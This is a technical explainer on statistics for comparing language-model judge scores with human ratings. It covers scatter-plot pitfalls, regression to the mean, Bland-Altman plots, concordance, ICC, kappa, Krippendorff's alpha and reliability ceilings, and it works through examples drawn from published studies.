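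The last pattern is a cluster of points at the right-hand edge, which appears when people give most items the top score. No point there can be above the diagonal, so every disagreement means the model scored lower. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the score distributions for SummEval's news summaries. For fluency, 88% of the human ratings were 5s, while Gemini-Pro gave 77% of the summaries a 3 and almost none a 5. Nearly all of the human 5s must therefore be paired with a lower model score, which puts about 88% or more of the points below the diagonal. The average score was about 4.8 from people and 2.9 from the model.

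A pile-up also hides how well the model distinguishes good items from better ones. Gemini-Pro's 3s and 4s may have separated decent sentences from excellent ones, but the human scores in that column are all the same, so the plot can't show whether they did. Points on the diagonal can be just as uninformative. Mistral-v3 gave 97% of the summaries a 5 for consistency with the article, and 89% of the human ratings were also 5s. Most of the points are therefore in the top right corner, exactly on the diagonal, but a judge that gave every summary a 5 would have put them there too.

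### Overlapping points and mismatched axes

If both raters use whole numbers from 1 to 5, a point can be in only 25 places. A plot of 1,600 summaries then shows at most 25 dots, and a dot for one summary looks the same as a dot for 400. A reader can notice an outlier at (5, 1) but mistake a large group at (4, 3) for a single summary.

The usual remedy for overlapping points is jitter, which shifts each point by a small random amount, such as up to 0.2 in each direction. Items with the same pair of scores then appear as a clump whose density reflects their number. But jitter also moves points off the diagonal. An item that both raters scored 4 might appear at (4.15, 3.90), which looks like slight under-scoring, and about half the exact matches will end up below the line. The counts and the signed gap should therefore be calculated from the original scores. A table of counts, or dots whose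 area grows with the number of items, shows the size of each group without moving any points.

Unequal axis ranges are more misleading. Plotting software often fits each axis to the data, so the human axis might run from 1 to 5 and the model axis from 2 to 4. The line from corner to corner is then y = 1.5 + 0.5x instead of y=x. The scores of the compressed judge described above would follow this line, so it would appear to agree with people perfectly. The safest layout is a square plot with the same range on both axes and the line y=x drawn from its equation.

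The y=x line is meaningful only when both sets of scores are on the same scale. If people score from 1 to 5 and the model from 0 to 10, someone has to convert one set first. The obvious conversion matches the ends of the two scales, which assumes that a model's 5 out of 10 is equivalent to a person's 3 out of 5. Any overall difference between the two sets of scores on the plot then depends partly on that assumption.

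### A fitted line is a different line

Many scatter plots include a line that the software has fitted to the points. The standard method, least squares, chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is the sum of the products of the two raters' deviations divided by the sum of the squared human deviations. For the six summaries, that is 4.5 / 5.83 = 0.77. The line must also pass through the point given by the two averages, (3.67, 3), so its intercept is 0.17 and its equation is y = 0.17 + 0.77x.

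| Item | Panel mean | Model score | Distance from y=x | Fitted value | Distance from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2 | 0 | 1.71 | +0.29 |
| B | 3.0 | 2 | −1.0 | 2.49 | −0.49 |
| C | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 2.87 | +0.13 |
| D | 4.0 | 3 | −1.0 | 3.26 | −0.26 |
| E | 4.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 3.64 | +0.36 |
| F | 5.0 | 4 | −1.0 | 4.03 | −0.03 |

Five items are below the diagonal, but only three are below the fitted line. The points' signed vertical distances from a least-squares line always add up to zero, however harshly the model scores, because the line moves down with the points. An item's position below the fitted line shows only that the model scored it lower than it usually scores items with the same human rating.

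Comparing the fitted line with the y=x diagonal shows whether the model scores higher or lower than human raters. Here the fitted line is 0.29 points below the diagonal at a human score of 2 and 0.97 points below it at 5. The lines would meet at 0.75, which is off the scale, so this model's typical score is too low throughout, and the gap is largest for the items humans scored highest.

Points can lie close to a fitted line that is far from the y=x line, in which case the correlation is high but the agreement is poor. Bland and Altman give the example of calipers that measure body fat by pinching a fold of skin, and so measure two thicknesses of fat. If the readings are plotted against the single thickness, the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 2. The correlation is 1, but every reading is double the single thickness.

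### Why an accurate model can seem harsh on the best items

A fitted slope below 1 looks like compression, but random error in the human scores can produce it even when the model is perfect. The effect is called regression to the mean. Suppose each human score h is the item's true quality T plus a random error e that averages zero and has nothing to do with quality. (True quality can simply mean the average that a very large panel would give.) The reliability of the human scores is the share of their variance that comes from true quality:

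R = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(e)]

The slope of a least-squares line for the model's scores m is their covariance with the human scores, which is the average product of the two deviations, divided by the variance of the human scores. Now let the model report true quality exactly, so that m = T. Since the errors are unrelated to quality, the covariance of T + e with T is just Var(T), and so:

slope = Cov(h, m) / Var(h) = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(e)] = R

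Suppose the model makes no errors and both sets of scores average 3.5. If the reliability is 0.6, the slope is 0.6. The model then gives the items that people scored 5 an average of 3.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 4.4, and those that people scored 2 an average of 2.6. It seems to under-score the higher-rated items by 0.6 points and over-score the lower-rated ones by the same amount.

This happens because a human score of 5 is partly luck. Some items with a 5 are excellent, and others are merely good but got a generous rating. Selecting the 5s therefore selects for generous errors, and a model that doesn't share those errors will score the group lower. Likewise, the items with the lowest human scores include some that people rated too harshly, so the model will score that group higher.

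If the model does compress the scale, the two effects multiply. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide for epidemiologists, gives the general rule that the observed slope equals the true slope times the reliability of the variable on the horizontal axis. An observed slope of 0.48 with a reliability of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a true slope of 0.8. Random error in the model's own scores spreads the points out but does not change the fitted slope on average.

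Researchers in other fields have argued over the same artefact. Some researchers believe that the body compensates for exercise by using less energy elsewhere. The evidence has included a slope below 1 when total energy spent is plotted against energy spent on activity. According to *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity Additive or Constrained?*, errors in measuring activity could produce such a slope even when the true slope is 1.

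### Using one person to group and another to compare

The remedy is to use one person's scores to sort the items into groups and a different person's scores to measure the gap. The second person's errors did not affect the sorting, so they should average to zero within each group.

In an invented example, 48 items have a true quality of 2, 3 or 4, with 16 items at each level, and the model always gives the true score. Two people also rate every item. Each person's rating is right half the time, one point too high a quarter of the time and one point too low a quarter of the time, and the two people's errors are unrelated.

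| First person's score | Items | Model's average | Gap from first person | Second person's average | Gap from second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | +1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.33 | +0.33 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.67 | −0.33 | 3.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Compared with the first person's scores, the model seems to rate the best items a full point too low and the worst a full point too high, but this gap disappears in every row when the second person's scores are used instead. If the model really tended to score strong items lower, the last column would still be negative in the bottom rows. The gaps would be noisier with real data, so it makes sense to repeat the exercise with the two people's roles reversed and average the results. This also keeps one person's general severity from being mistaken for the model's.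 With three raters, one rater's scores can be used to sort the items and the other two raters' scores can be compared with the model's.

The method depends on the two people making independent errors. If smooth prose leads both to score empty summaries too high, the second person's average will also be too high, and an accurate model will still look harsh.

Averaging more people's scores also reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the mean of three people's has a reliability of 3 × 0.6 / (1 + 2 × 0.6) = 0.82, so a perfect model would have a slope of 0.82. Dividing an observed slope by the reliability corrects the slope, but *Regression dilution bias* cautions that no such calculation can remove the random error from an individual value.

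Regression to the mean affects the signed gap over items chosen for their high human scores, but not the gap over all the items, because the human errors average zero across the full set. In the example above, the model's signed gap is zero over all 48 items but −0.5 over the 16 items that the first person scored 4 or 5. A test set of outputs that human raters liked will make almost any judge look severe if the same ratings serve as the reference.

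Error in the human scores probably doesn't fully explain either of the two unusual slopes. In the manuscript study, the models' averages changed by at most 0.2 points while the human averages changed by 3.4, a slope of about 0.06. For human error alone to produce that slope, the reviewers' scores would have to be almost pure noise, so the models' failure to separate good manuscripts from bad ones is probably real. The decompiled-code study grouped items by whether the code was raw or tidied, not by a noisy score, so human error cannot explain its slope.

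The result from Staab and colleagues is harder to interpret. People gave higher bias scores than the judge where the judge's scores were low, and slightly lower ones where its scores were high, so their scores were compressed relative to the judge's. Staab and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the people read bullet-point summaries while the judge read full answers. But the plot groups the items by the judge's score, so random error in the judge's scores would also make the people's scores look compressed. Each rater's scores can even look compressed relative to the other's in the same data. If you regress the model's scores on the human scores, and then the human scores on the model's, the two slopes always multiply to r², where r is the correlation. When both sets of scores are equally spread out, both slopes equal r, so with r = 0.6 the fitted line has a slope of 0.6 whichever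 rater is on the horizontal axis.

### The Report Cards study

A plot in *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) is a useful test of these rules, because a reader could easily take it as evidence that models score low. In the study, language models wrote report cards, which are short descriptions of other models' strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen volunteers familiar with the subjects then gave 230 annotations. For each one, a volunteer saw a question, a model's answer and the relevant extract from that model's report card, and rated the extract from 1 to 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity. The average rating was above 4 for all three.

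The researchers also gave a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, the same instructions and plotted its scores against the volunteers'. They describe the alignment as weak to moderate, and adding examples of human ratings to the prompt did not help much. According to the caption, the plot's dashed lines "represent the correlation for scores with a reasonable amount of samples", which most likely means they are trend lines fitted to the parts of the scale with enough data. Although y=x is usually drawn as a dashed line too, the first version of the paper does not call these lines y=x, and a point below one of them is not necessarily an item that the model scored lower than the volunteer did.

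The numbers in the appendix do not show whether the model scored higher or lower than the human raters either. For each dimension, the appendix gives a Spearman correlation, a kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) and a mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the two scores. This error would be the same for a model that was always a point too low as for one that was always a point too high. The paper gives no signed difference for relevance, informativeness or clarity, so it is not evidence that the model scored lower on any of them. The project's web page repeats that the human averages were above 4 and gives no averages for the model.

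Because the volunteers' scores averaged more than 4 out of 5, the model's average could be less than one point above theirs but more than three points below, so any large gap had to be downward. Most of the human scores must also have been close together at the top of the scale. That tends to lower a correlation, so the weak alignment may partly reflect how good the report cards were.

The average model score and average human score for each dimension would have answered the question. *COMPREHEND* (November 2026), which also uses models to describe the contents of benchmarks, reports these averages for a newer judge. Mechanical Turk workers and GPT-5.4 mini rated each description's faithfulness and informativeness for examples inside and outside the group it covered. The judge's averages were very close to the workers', except that it scored informativeness lower for examples inside the group.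 The comparison covered only thirty tasks, with at least three workers on each.

### Plotting the differences instead

When most of the points are close to the diagonal, it is hard to see how far off they are. Bland and Altman proposed what is now called a Bland-Altman plot, with the difference between the two scores on the vertical axis and their average on the horizontal axis. Pairs of scores that agree exactly fall on a horizontal line at zero. A second horizontal line marks the mean difference, and two more mark the limits of agreement, 1.96 standard deviations above and below that mean. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between the limits.

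Their example compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. For 17 people, the correlation was 0.94 and the points on the ordinary scatter plot were all fairly near the diagonal. The mean difference was only −2.1 litres per minute. But the limits of agreement, which they calculated by rounding 1.96 standard deviations to two, ran from −79.7 to 75.5, far too wide for the meters to be interchangeable in a clinic. The readings ranged from under 200 to over 650, so a difference of 80 looked small on the ordinary plot.

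For the six summaries, the differences have a mean of −0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.41, which puts the limits at −1.47 and 0.13. The model's score on a given summary could therefore be from about a point and a half too low to slightly too high. Six items are far too few to fix the limits precisely. Each limit has a standard error of about 0.29 by Bland and Altman's approximate formula, √(3s²/n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences.

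A Bland–Altman plot is most useful when the differences change with the level of quality. If the cloud fans out to the right, the raters disagree more about good items than about bad ones. If it slopes downwards, the model is relatively harsher on good items. Researchers can test for such a trend by fitting a line to the differences, as *Reliability of pressure-volume loop parameters derived from transthoracic echocardiography* does for heart measurements. *Comparing English Essay Scoring*, presented in April 2026, applied the method to LLM raters on 1,244 essays by non-native speakers. It reports a correlation of 0.58 between ChatGPT-4o and the human raters, with systematic discrepancies, especially at the extremes of the scale.

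Noise can still cause a slope of this kind. Bland and Altman's follow-up, *Comparing methods of measurement* (1995), showed that plotting the difference against the standard method alone makes the two appear related even when they aren't, and that plotting it against the average is unlikely to mislead in this way. The average works well when the two raters have similar spreads. But the covariance between the difference m − h and the average is half of Var(m) − Var(h), so the plot slopes downwards whenever the model's scores are less spread out than the human ones, whatever the reason. For the perfect model, with human scores of reliability 0.6, the differences have a slope of −0.4 against the human scores and −0.29 against the averages. Using the average reduces the artefact but doesn't remove it, so the two-rater method is still the better check.

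Short scales can make agreement look better or worse than it is. On a scale of 1 to 5, two raters whose average is 4.5 can differ by at most one point, while two whose average is 3 can differ by four. The cloud of points therefore narrows at both ends, which can look like better agreement about very good and very bad items. The limits of agreement can also suggest poor agreement when few differences are large. *Pitfalls in the statistical examination and interpretation* compared patients' and physicians' ratings on a five-point scale, and for one question the limits were −1.02 and 1.71, although 96.8% of the differences were no more than one point.

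An ordinary scatter plot is better than a Bland–Altman plot when people have given most of the summaries a 5. On a Bland–Altman plot, those summaries form a slanting stripe. A summary with a human 5 and a model 2 has an average of 3.5 and a difference of −3, while one with a human 5 and a model 4 has an average of 4.5 and a difference of −1. This makes the model appear harshest on middling summaries, even though people gave every summary in the stripe a 5.

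## Which statistics register a difference in level?

The simplest statistic that registers a difference in level is the signed gap (model minus human), which is −0.67 for the six summaries. Like a correlation, the gap should be reported with a confidence interval. The six differences have a standard deviation of 0.41, so the standard error is 0.41 / √6 = 0.17. The 95% interval, which uses the t distribution because there are only six items, runs from −1.10 to −0.24.

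Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed gap. Suppose one judge's errors on four summaries are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and another judge's are −1 every time. The first judge has a signed gap of 0 and the second has a gap of −1, but both have a mean absolute error of 1, because that measure drops the signs. Someone who saw only the signed gap would think the first judge was perfect. The Report Cards study gives the absolute error but not the signed gap, so its readers couldn't tell two such judges apart.

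The mean absolute error is never smaller than the size of the signed gap. The two are equal when no two errors have opposite signs, as with the six summaries, where both are 0.67. If the absolute error is much larger than the gap, most of the disagreement is about individual items rather than level.

Both statistics are in points, and a gap of half a point is larger relative to a scale of 1 to 5 than to a scale of 0 to 100. Dividing the gap by the range of the scale corrects for this, so 0.67 points becomes 17% of the range from 1 to 5. The standardised mean difference instead divides the gap by a standard deviation of the scores. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) uses it alongside measures of agreement. Using the panel's standard deviation of 1.08, the gap for the six summaries is −0.62 standard deviations. The same gap in points would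 give a much larger standardised difference if the summaries were all about equally good, because the standard deviation would be smaller.

### Lin's concordance correlation coefficient

Some statistics combine order and level in one number. Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, which dates from 1989, measures how close the points on a scatter plot are to the y=x line:

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean x − mean y)²]

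Here cov is the covariance and var the variance, each an average over the items. For the six summaries, the covariance is 0.75, the variances are 0.97 and 0.67, and the squared difference between the means is 0.44. The coefficient is therefore 1.5 / 2.08 = 0.72. (Software that divides by n − 1 instead of n gives 0.75.) Subtracting 1 from every model score changes only the squared difference, which rises from 0.44 to 2.78, so the coefficient falls to 1.5 / 4.42 = 0.34.

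The coefficient can also be calculated from squared differences. The average squared difference between the model's scores and the panel's is 0.58. If the model's scores were shuffled at random among the summaries, the average would be 2.08, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.58 / 2.08 = 0.72. A coefficient of 1 means the model and the panel gave every summary the same score, and 0 means the model's scores are no closer to the panel's than shuffled scores would be.

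As Hutson and Yu (2021), in *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient*, explain, the coefficient is the product of Pearson's r and a second factor, C, which depends only on the means and standard deviations (s):

C = 2 × s(x) × s(y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean x − mean y)²]

For the six summaries this is 0.93 × 0.77. When the model becomes a point harsher, r doesn't change and C falls to 0.36. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* divides C further, into a scale shift and a location shift:

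C = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

The scale shift v is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 1.21. The location shift u is the difference between the means divided by √(s(x) × s(y)), and here u² = 0.55. If the means were equal, u would be 0 and C would be 0.98. Nearly all of the shortfall in C therefore comes from the model's lower scoring, and the rest from the slightly narrower spread of its scores.

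This split is worth doing whenever a paper gives enough numbers, because the coefficient alone doesn't show what kind of error lowered it or whether the judge scores too high or too low. A judge with the same mean and spread as the panel but a correlation of only 0.72 would also have a CCC of 0.72. That judge would put many items in the wrong order, whereas the six-summary model orders them almost perfectly but scores them too low.

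### Two kinds of intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) extends the idea to any number of raters. It comes from a model that treats each score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + residual

The item effect is how much better or worse than average an item is. The rater effect is a rater's severity or leniency across all the items, and the residual is whatever is left, including a rater's quirks about particular items. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive two coefficients from this model by dividing the variance of the item effects by different totals:

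ICC for absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

ICC for consistency = item variance / (item variance + residual variance)

The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation counts differences in rater severity as error, and the consistency form ignores them. With the panel mean and the model as the two raters, the six summaries have an estimated item variance of 0.90, a rater variance of 0.21 and a residual variance of 0.08, so absolute agreement is 0.76 and consistency is 0.92. If the model scored every summary one point lower, the rater variance would rise to 1.38 and absolute agreement would fall to 0.38, but consistency would stay at 0.92.

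Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both forms, since a consistency value well above the agreement value is a sign that some raters score systematically higher than others. An F-test can check whether the difference between raters might be due to chance. For the six summaries, F = 16 and p is about 0.01. As with correlations, a small p-value doesn't mean that the difference is large.

Papers often report an "ICC" without specifying the form. ICC(2,1) and ICC(A,1) both refer to the absolute-agreement form, while ICC(3,1) and ICC(C,1) refer to the consistency form. The final 1 means that the figure applies to a single rater's scores. A k in its place means that it applies to the average of k raters' scores, and this ICC is nearly always higher. For the six summaries, the average of the panel's and the model's scores has an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.86, but that measures the reliability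 of a combined score that few people plan to use. Cronbach's alpha, familiar from questionnaire research, is the consistency form for averages, so it too is unaffected by severity.

### Quadratically weighted kappa

Research on essay scoring mostly reports quadratically weighted kappa. Kappa compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

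The quadratic weight for a pair of scores is their difference squared, so one error of two points counts as much as four errors of one point. The expected disagreement is the disagreement that would result if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them to items at random.

Quadratic kappa makes the same comparison with shuffled scores as the concordance coefficient. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) expresses kappa in terms of means, variances and covariance, and the formula is identical to the concordance coefficient when the variances and covariance are calculated by dividing by n. Kappa for the six summaries is therefore also 0.72, and it also falls to 0.34 after the one-point shift. However, kappa needs fixed categories, and panel means such as 3.5 are not on the original scale. The 0.72 treats half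 points as separate categories. Rounding the panel means to whole numbers first gives 0.67.

De Raadt and colleagues also show that, for two raters with a positive correlation, Pearson's r is at least as high as the consistency ICC, which is at least as high as quadratic kappa. In one of their examples, two observers rated the same teacher on 35 aspects of a lesson, and the three values were 0.83, 0.81 and 0.77. Across their simulated and real data, the choice among these coefficients rarely changed the conclusion about whether raters agreed. But the three are close only when the raters' means and variances are close, so this finding can't be assumed to hold for a language model that may score a full point lower than people. For the harsher model in the six-summary example, r is 0.93 and kappa is 0.34.

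Kappa depends on how the scores are distributed as well as on the errors. Suppose people and a model rate two sets of 100 summaries:

| | Both give 5 | Both give 4 | People 5, model 4 | People 4, model 5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −0.11 |
| Set 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.60 |

In both sets the model matches people on 80 summaries, is a point too low on 10 and a point too high on 10. Its signed gap is 0 and its mean absolute error is 0.2. In set 1, though, both raters give 5s so often that they would disagree less by chance than they actually do, which makes kappa negative. Kappas from two datasets are therefore hard to compare, and verbal labels for kappa don't help much. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of essay scoring, uses the conventional bands, in which 0.60 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, but warns that kappa is sensitive to score distributions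 and to how the scale is defined. Kappa can also rank judges differently from Kendall's tau, as it did in a study of debate speeches.

*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that both human and model scores for graduate students' writing were bunched around their averages. It therefore added the adjacent agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters differ by no more than one point. This avoids the chance correction but detects severity poorly, because a judge that scores every item exactly one point too low still has perfect adjacent agreement. The six-summary model has 100% adjacent agreement before the extra shift, and only one of the six summaries is still within a point after it.

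### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha also equals 1 minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, designed it for any number of raters, even if some have skipped items. The user chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. For ratings treated as evenly spaced numbers, called interval data, the distance is the squared difference, as in quadratic kappa. In Krippendorff's example with four observers and 12 items, the same ratings give an alpha of 0.743 when treated as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as interval data.

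Unlike kappa, alpha calculates expected disagreement by pooling all the scores, regardless of who gave them, and taking the average squared difference between any two. For the six summaries, alpha is 0.71, close to kappa. After the one-point shift, alpha is 0.12 and kappa is 0.34. Alpha falls further because random pairs from the pool often contain two scores from the same rater, and the shift doesn't change the difference between those scores. Its expected disagreement therefore rises less than kappa's and offsets less of the observed disagreement.

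A large enough gap between the model's scores and the panel's can reduce alpha to zero even when both rank the items in the same order. With many items, this happens when the gap is twice the standard deviation of the scores. For example, if the standard deviation is half a point and the model always scores 1 point below the panel, r is 1, kappa is 0.33 and alpha is about 0.

Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, shows that interval alpha is an intraclass correlation from a simpler model, with item effects and residuals but no rater effect. The residual therefore includes both a rater's severity and random error. Liljequist and colleagues advise against this one-way ICC when raters differ systematically, because it then estimates neither absolute agreement nor consistency. Alpha is still a reasonable test of whether raters are interchangeable, since interchangeable raters should not differ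 in severity, but it is a poor way to find out why raters are not interchangeable.

Here are the values for the six summaries before and after the model becomes a point harsher:

| Statistic | Original scores | One point lower |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Concordance correlation | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.72 | 0.34 |
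| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Signed gap | −0.67 | −1.67 |

### Agreement on three grading scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models with people using the absolute-agreement ICC instead of a correlation. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Each student and model rated every item three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The students used the different scales in sessions about a week or more apart, so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier scores.

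The main comparison was between the average of the 12 people and the average of the six models:

| Scale | ICC, people and models | Mean absolute error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale overall, but the differences are small. Treating its ICC of 0.853 like an ordinary correlation gives a rough 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the ICCs of the other two scales. A proper test would resample the items together, because the same items were rated on all three scales. The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement on only four of the six benchmarks. It is a sensible default, but the evidence that it beats 0–100 is weak.

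The results for each benchmark matter more. On the 0–5 scale they were:

| Benchmark | What raters scored | ICC, people and models | Mean absolute error | Reliability of the human average | Reliability of the model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 10.2% | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| MoralChoice | Moral quality of a decision | 0.891 | 9.5% | 0.949 | 0.957 |
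| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a statement | 0.862 | 13.0% | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| SummEval | Quality of a news summary | 0.582 | 10.0% | 0.930 | 0.573 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of an answer | 0.565 | 15.7% | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of a chatbot's answers | 0.517 | 8.5% | 0.899 | 0.632 |

The pooled ICC of 0.853 is far above the values for the two writing-quality benchmarks, SummEval and MT-Bench. Li and colleagues call a similar pattern in the models' agreement with one another a "reliability illusion". The reliability of the six models' average was 0.944 across all items but only 0.573 on SummEval. Tasks with clear answers produce large differences between items, and those differences dominate the pooled variance.

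People and models were no further apart in points on the subjective tasks. Their average difference was about half a point out of 5 on both SummEval and STS-B, and the smallest error was on MT-Bench, which had the lowest ICC. An ICC compares errors with the variation between items, so a half-point error is serious if most of the summaries are within a point of each other. The low ICCs therefore show that the errors are large relative to the differences a user would want the judge to detect, not that models misjudge summaries by more points than sentence pairs. The ICCs are also imprecise because each benchmark had only 25 items. The rough interval for SummEval is 0.24 to 0.79.

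The figures for the averages also overstate how well individual judges perform. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the human average ranged from 0.816 for GPT-4o to 0.596 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.853 for the six models combined. The standard formula for converting the reliability of an average to that of a single rater gives about 0.18 for one model on SummEval and 0.53 for one person. Replacing one model with another could therefore change the scores a lot. The study gives only the absolute-agreement form, so it is unclear how much of the difference between models arises because some are harsher and how much because they rank the summaries differently.

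Changing the scale can also change a model's judgments. Li and colleagues converted the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and measured each model's agreement with itself across the three scales. Average agreement was 0.958 on MoralChoice but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral-7B's was 0.479. A model's 4 out of 5 is therefore not always equivalent to its 80 out of 100, and a difference in level between two studies may be partly due to their using different scales.

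Li and colleagues note that on SummEval the correlation between human and model scores was relatively high but the ICC was much lower, which suggests a difference in level or spread. Neither the ICC nor the absolute error shows the direction of a difference, so these results cannot show whether the models scored lower or higher than people.

### Matching the statistic to the use

Ranking items requires only that raters be consistent, but selecting them by a fixed score requires absolute agreement. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for ratings of attractiveness. The most direct check for a fixed pass mark is to count the items on which the two raters' decisions differ. With a pass mark of 4, the panel passes three of the six summaries and the model passes two of those three. If the model scored each summary one point lower, it would pass none.

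| Statistic | What it ignores | Use it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ, Kendall's tau | Level, spread and the size of differences | Picking the best items |
| Pearson's r | Level and spread | Checking whether scores follow a straight line |
| ICC, consistency | Level | Ranking items and comparing the differences between them |
| Signed gap | Errors that cancel, and the order of items | Measuring severity; comparing a system's average with a human average |
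| Mean absolute error | Direction of errors, and the order of items | Reporting individual scores, where users need to know the typical error in points |
| Concordance correlation, quadratically weighted kappa | Direction of the gap | Replacing one rater's scores with another's on the same scale |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Direction of the gap, and which rater is severe | The same, with several raters |
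| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | Which rater gave which score | Testing whether raters are interchangeable when some ratings are missing |
| Share of matching pass/fail decisions | Distance from the pass mark | Releasing or rejecting items at a fixed threshold |

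## How closely do model ratings track human ratings?

Published correlations between model and human ratings range from about zero to more than 0.9. The spread comes partly from differences in model quality and partly from the human raters, who may rate inconsistently or understand a rubric differently. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the highest correlation any judge could reach with the same raters and the correlation another person would reach.

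### The highest correlation a judge can reach

Suppose, as before, that each human score h is the item's true quality T plus a random error, with reliability R = Var(T) / Var(h). A judge that reported T exactly would have this correlation with the human scores:

r = Cov(h, T) / √[Var(h) × Var(T)] = Var(T) / √[Var(h) × Var(T)] = √[Var(T) / Var(h)] = √R

If a judge's errors are unrelated to the human raters' errors, its correlation with the human scores is √R times its correlation with T. The highest possible correlation is therefore √R, and a judge that makes its own errors falls below it.

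Averaging more raters raises the ceiling. If their errors are independent, the mean of k raters has the same variance from T as a single rating but only 1/k of the error variance. Writing R₁ for the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the mean is:

Rₖ = kR₁ / [1 + (k − 1)R₁]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, applied it to the three experts who rated SummEval's news summaries. For coherence, the reliability of a single expert was 0.559, estimated from the correlation between two experts' ratings. The ceiling follows in three steps:

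1. Multiply by the number of raters: 3 × 0.559 = 1.677.
2. Divide by 1 + 2 × 0.559 = 2.118, which gives a panel reliability of 0.79.
3. Take the square root, which gives a ceiling of 0.89.

A perfect judge of coherence would therefore have an expected correlation of 0.89 with this panel and √0.559 = 0.75 with a single member. With a panel of ten such experts, the expected correlation would rise to 0.96.

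Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without noise in the human ratings. Narayanan's judge, the open model Qwen2.5-32B, had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts on coherence, which becomes 0.64 when divided by the ceiling of 0.89. Most of the gap between 0.57 and 1 therefore remains after correcting for noise in the experts' ratings.

The calculation assumes that the experts' errors are independent, but in SummEval they weren't. The experts rated in two rounds, and in the second they could see one another's first-round scores. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71. If one expert persuades the others of a mistake, the formula counts the shared mistake as true quality and sets the ceiling too high for a judge that took no part in the exchange.

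### Comparing the judge with one more person

No human rater reaches the ceiling either, so a more practical test is whether the judge does as well as another person would. In a leave-one-rater-out comparison, researchers remove each person from the panel in turn and correlate that person's scores with the mean of the rest. They then compare these correlations with the judge's.

Leaving a person's own ratings out of the group average matters because including them inflates the correlation. If three people scored everything at random, each person's ratings would still have an expected correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with the average of all three.

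A fair comparison also requires equally reliable reference ratings for the judge and the person. One rater's expected correlation with another is R₁, but with the mean of k others it is √(R₁ × Rₖ), where Rₖ is the reliability of that mean. For coherence in SummEval, these are 0.56 with one other expert and 0.67 with the mean of three. If a paper compares the judge with the panel mean but compares people with one another in pairs, a judge as good as a person will appear to have a correlation about 0.1 higher.

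In Narayanan's figures, relevance was the only one of four dimensions on which the judge agreed with the panel about as closely as another expert did. The judge's correlation with the panel was 0.594, and one expert's correlation with the other two was 0.595. The corresponding figures were 0.57 and 0.72 for coherence, 0.43 and 0.79 for fluency, and 0.61 and 0.93 for consistency with the article. The experts had seen one another's scores, so these gaps probably exaggerate the judge's weakness.

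### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* turns this comparison into a yes-or-no decision. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. For numerical ratings, it works like this:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate how far the model's score is from the remaining people's scores, using the root mean square difference, and do the same for the left-out person's score.
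2. Find the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
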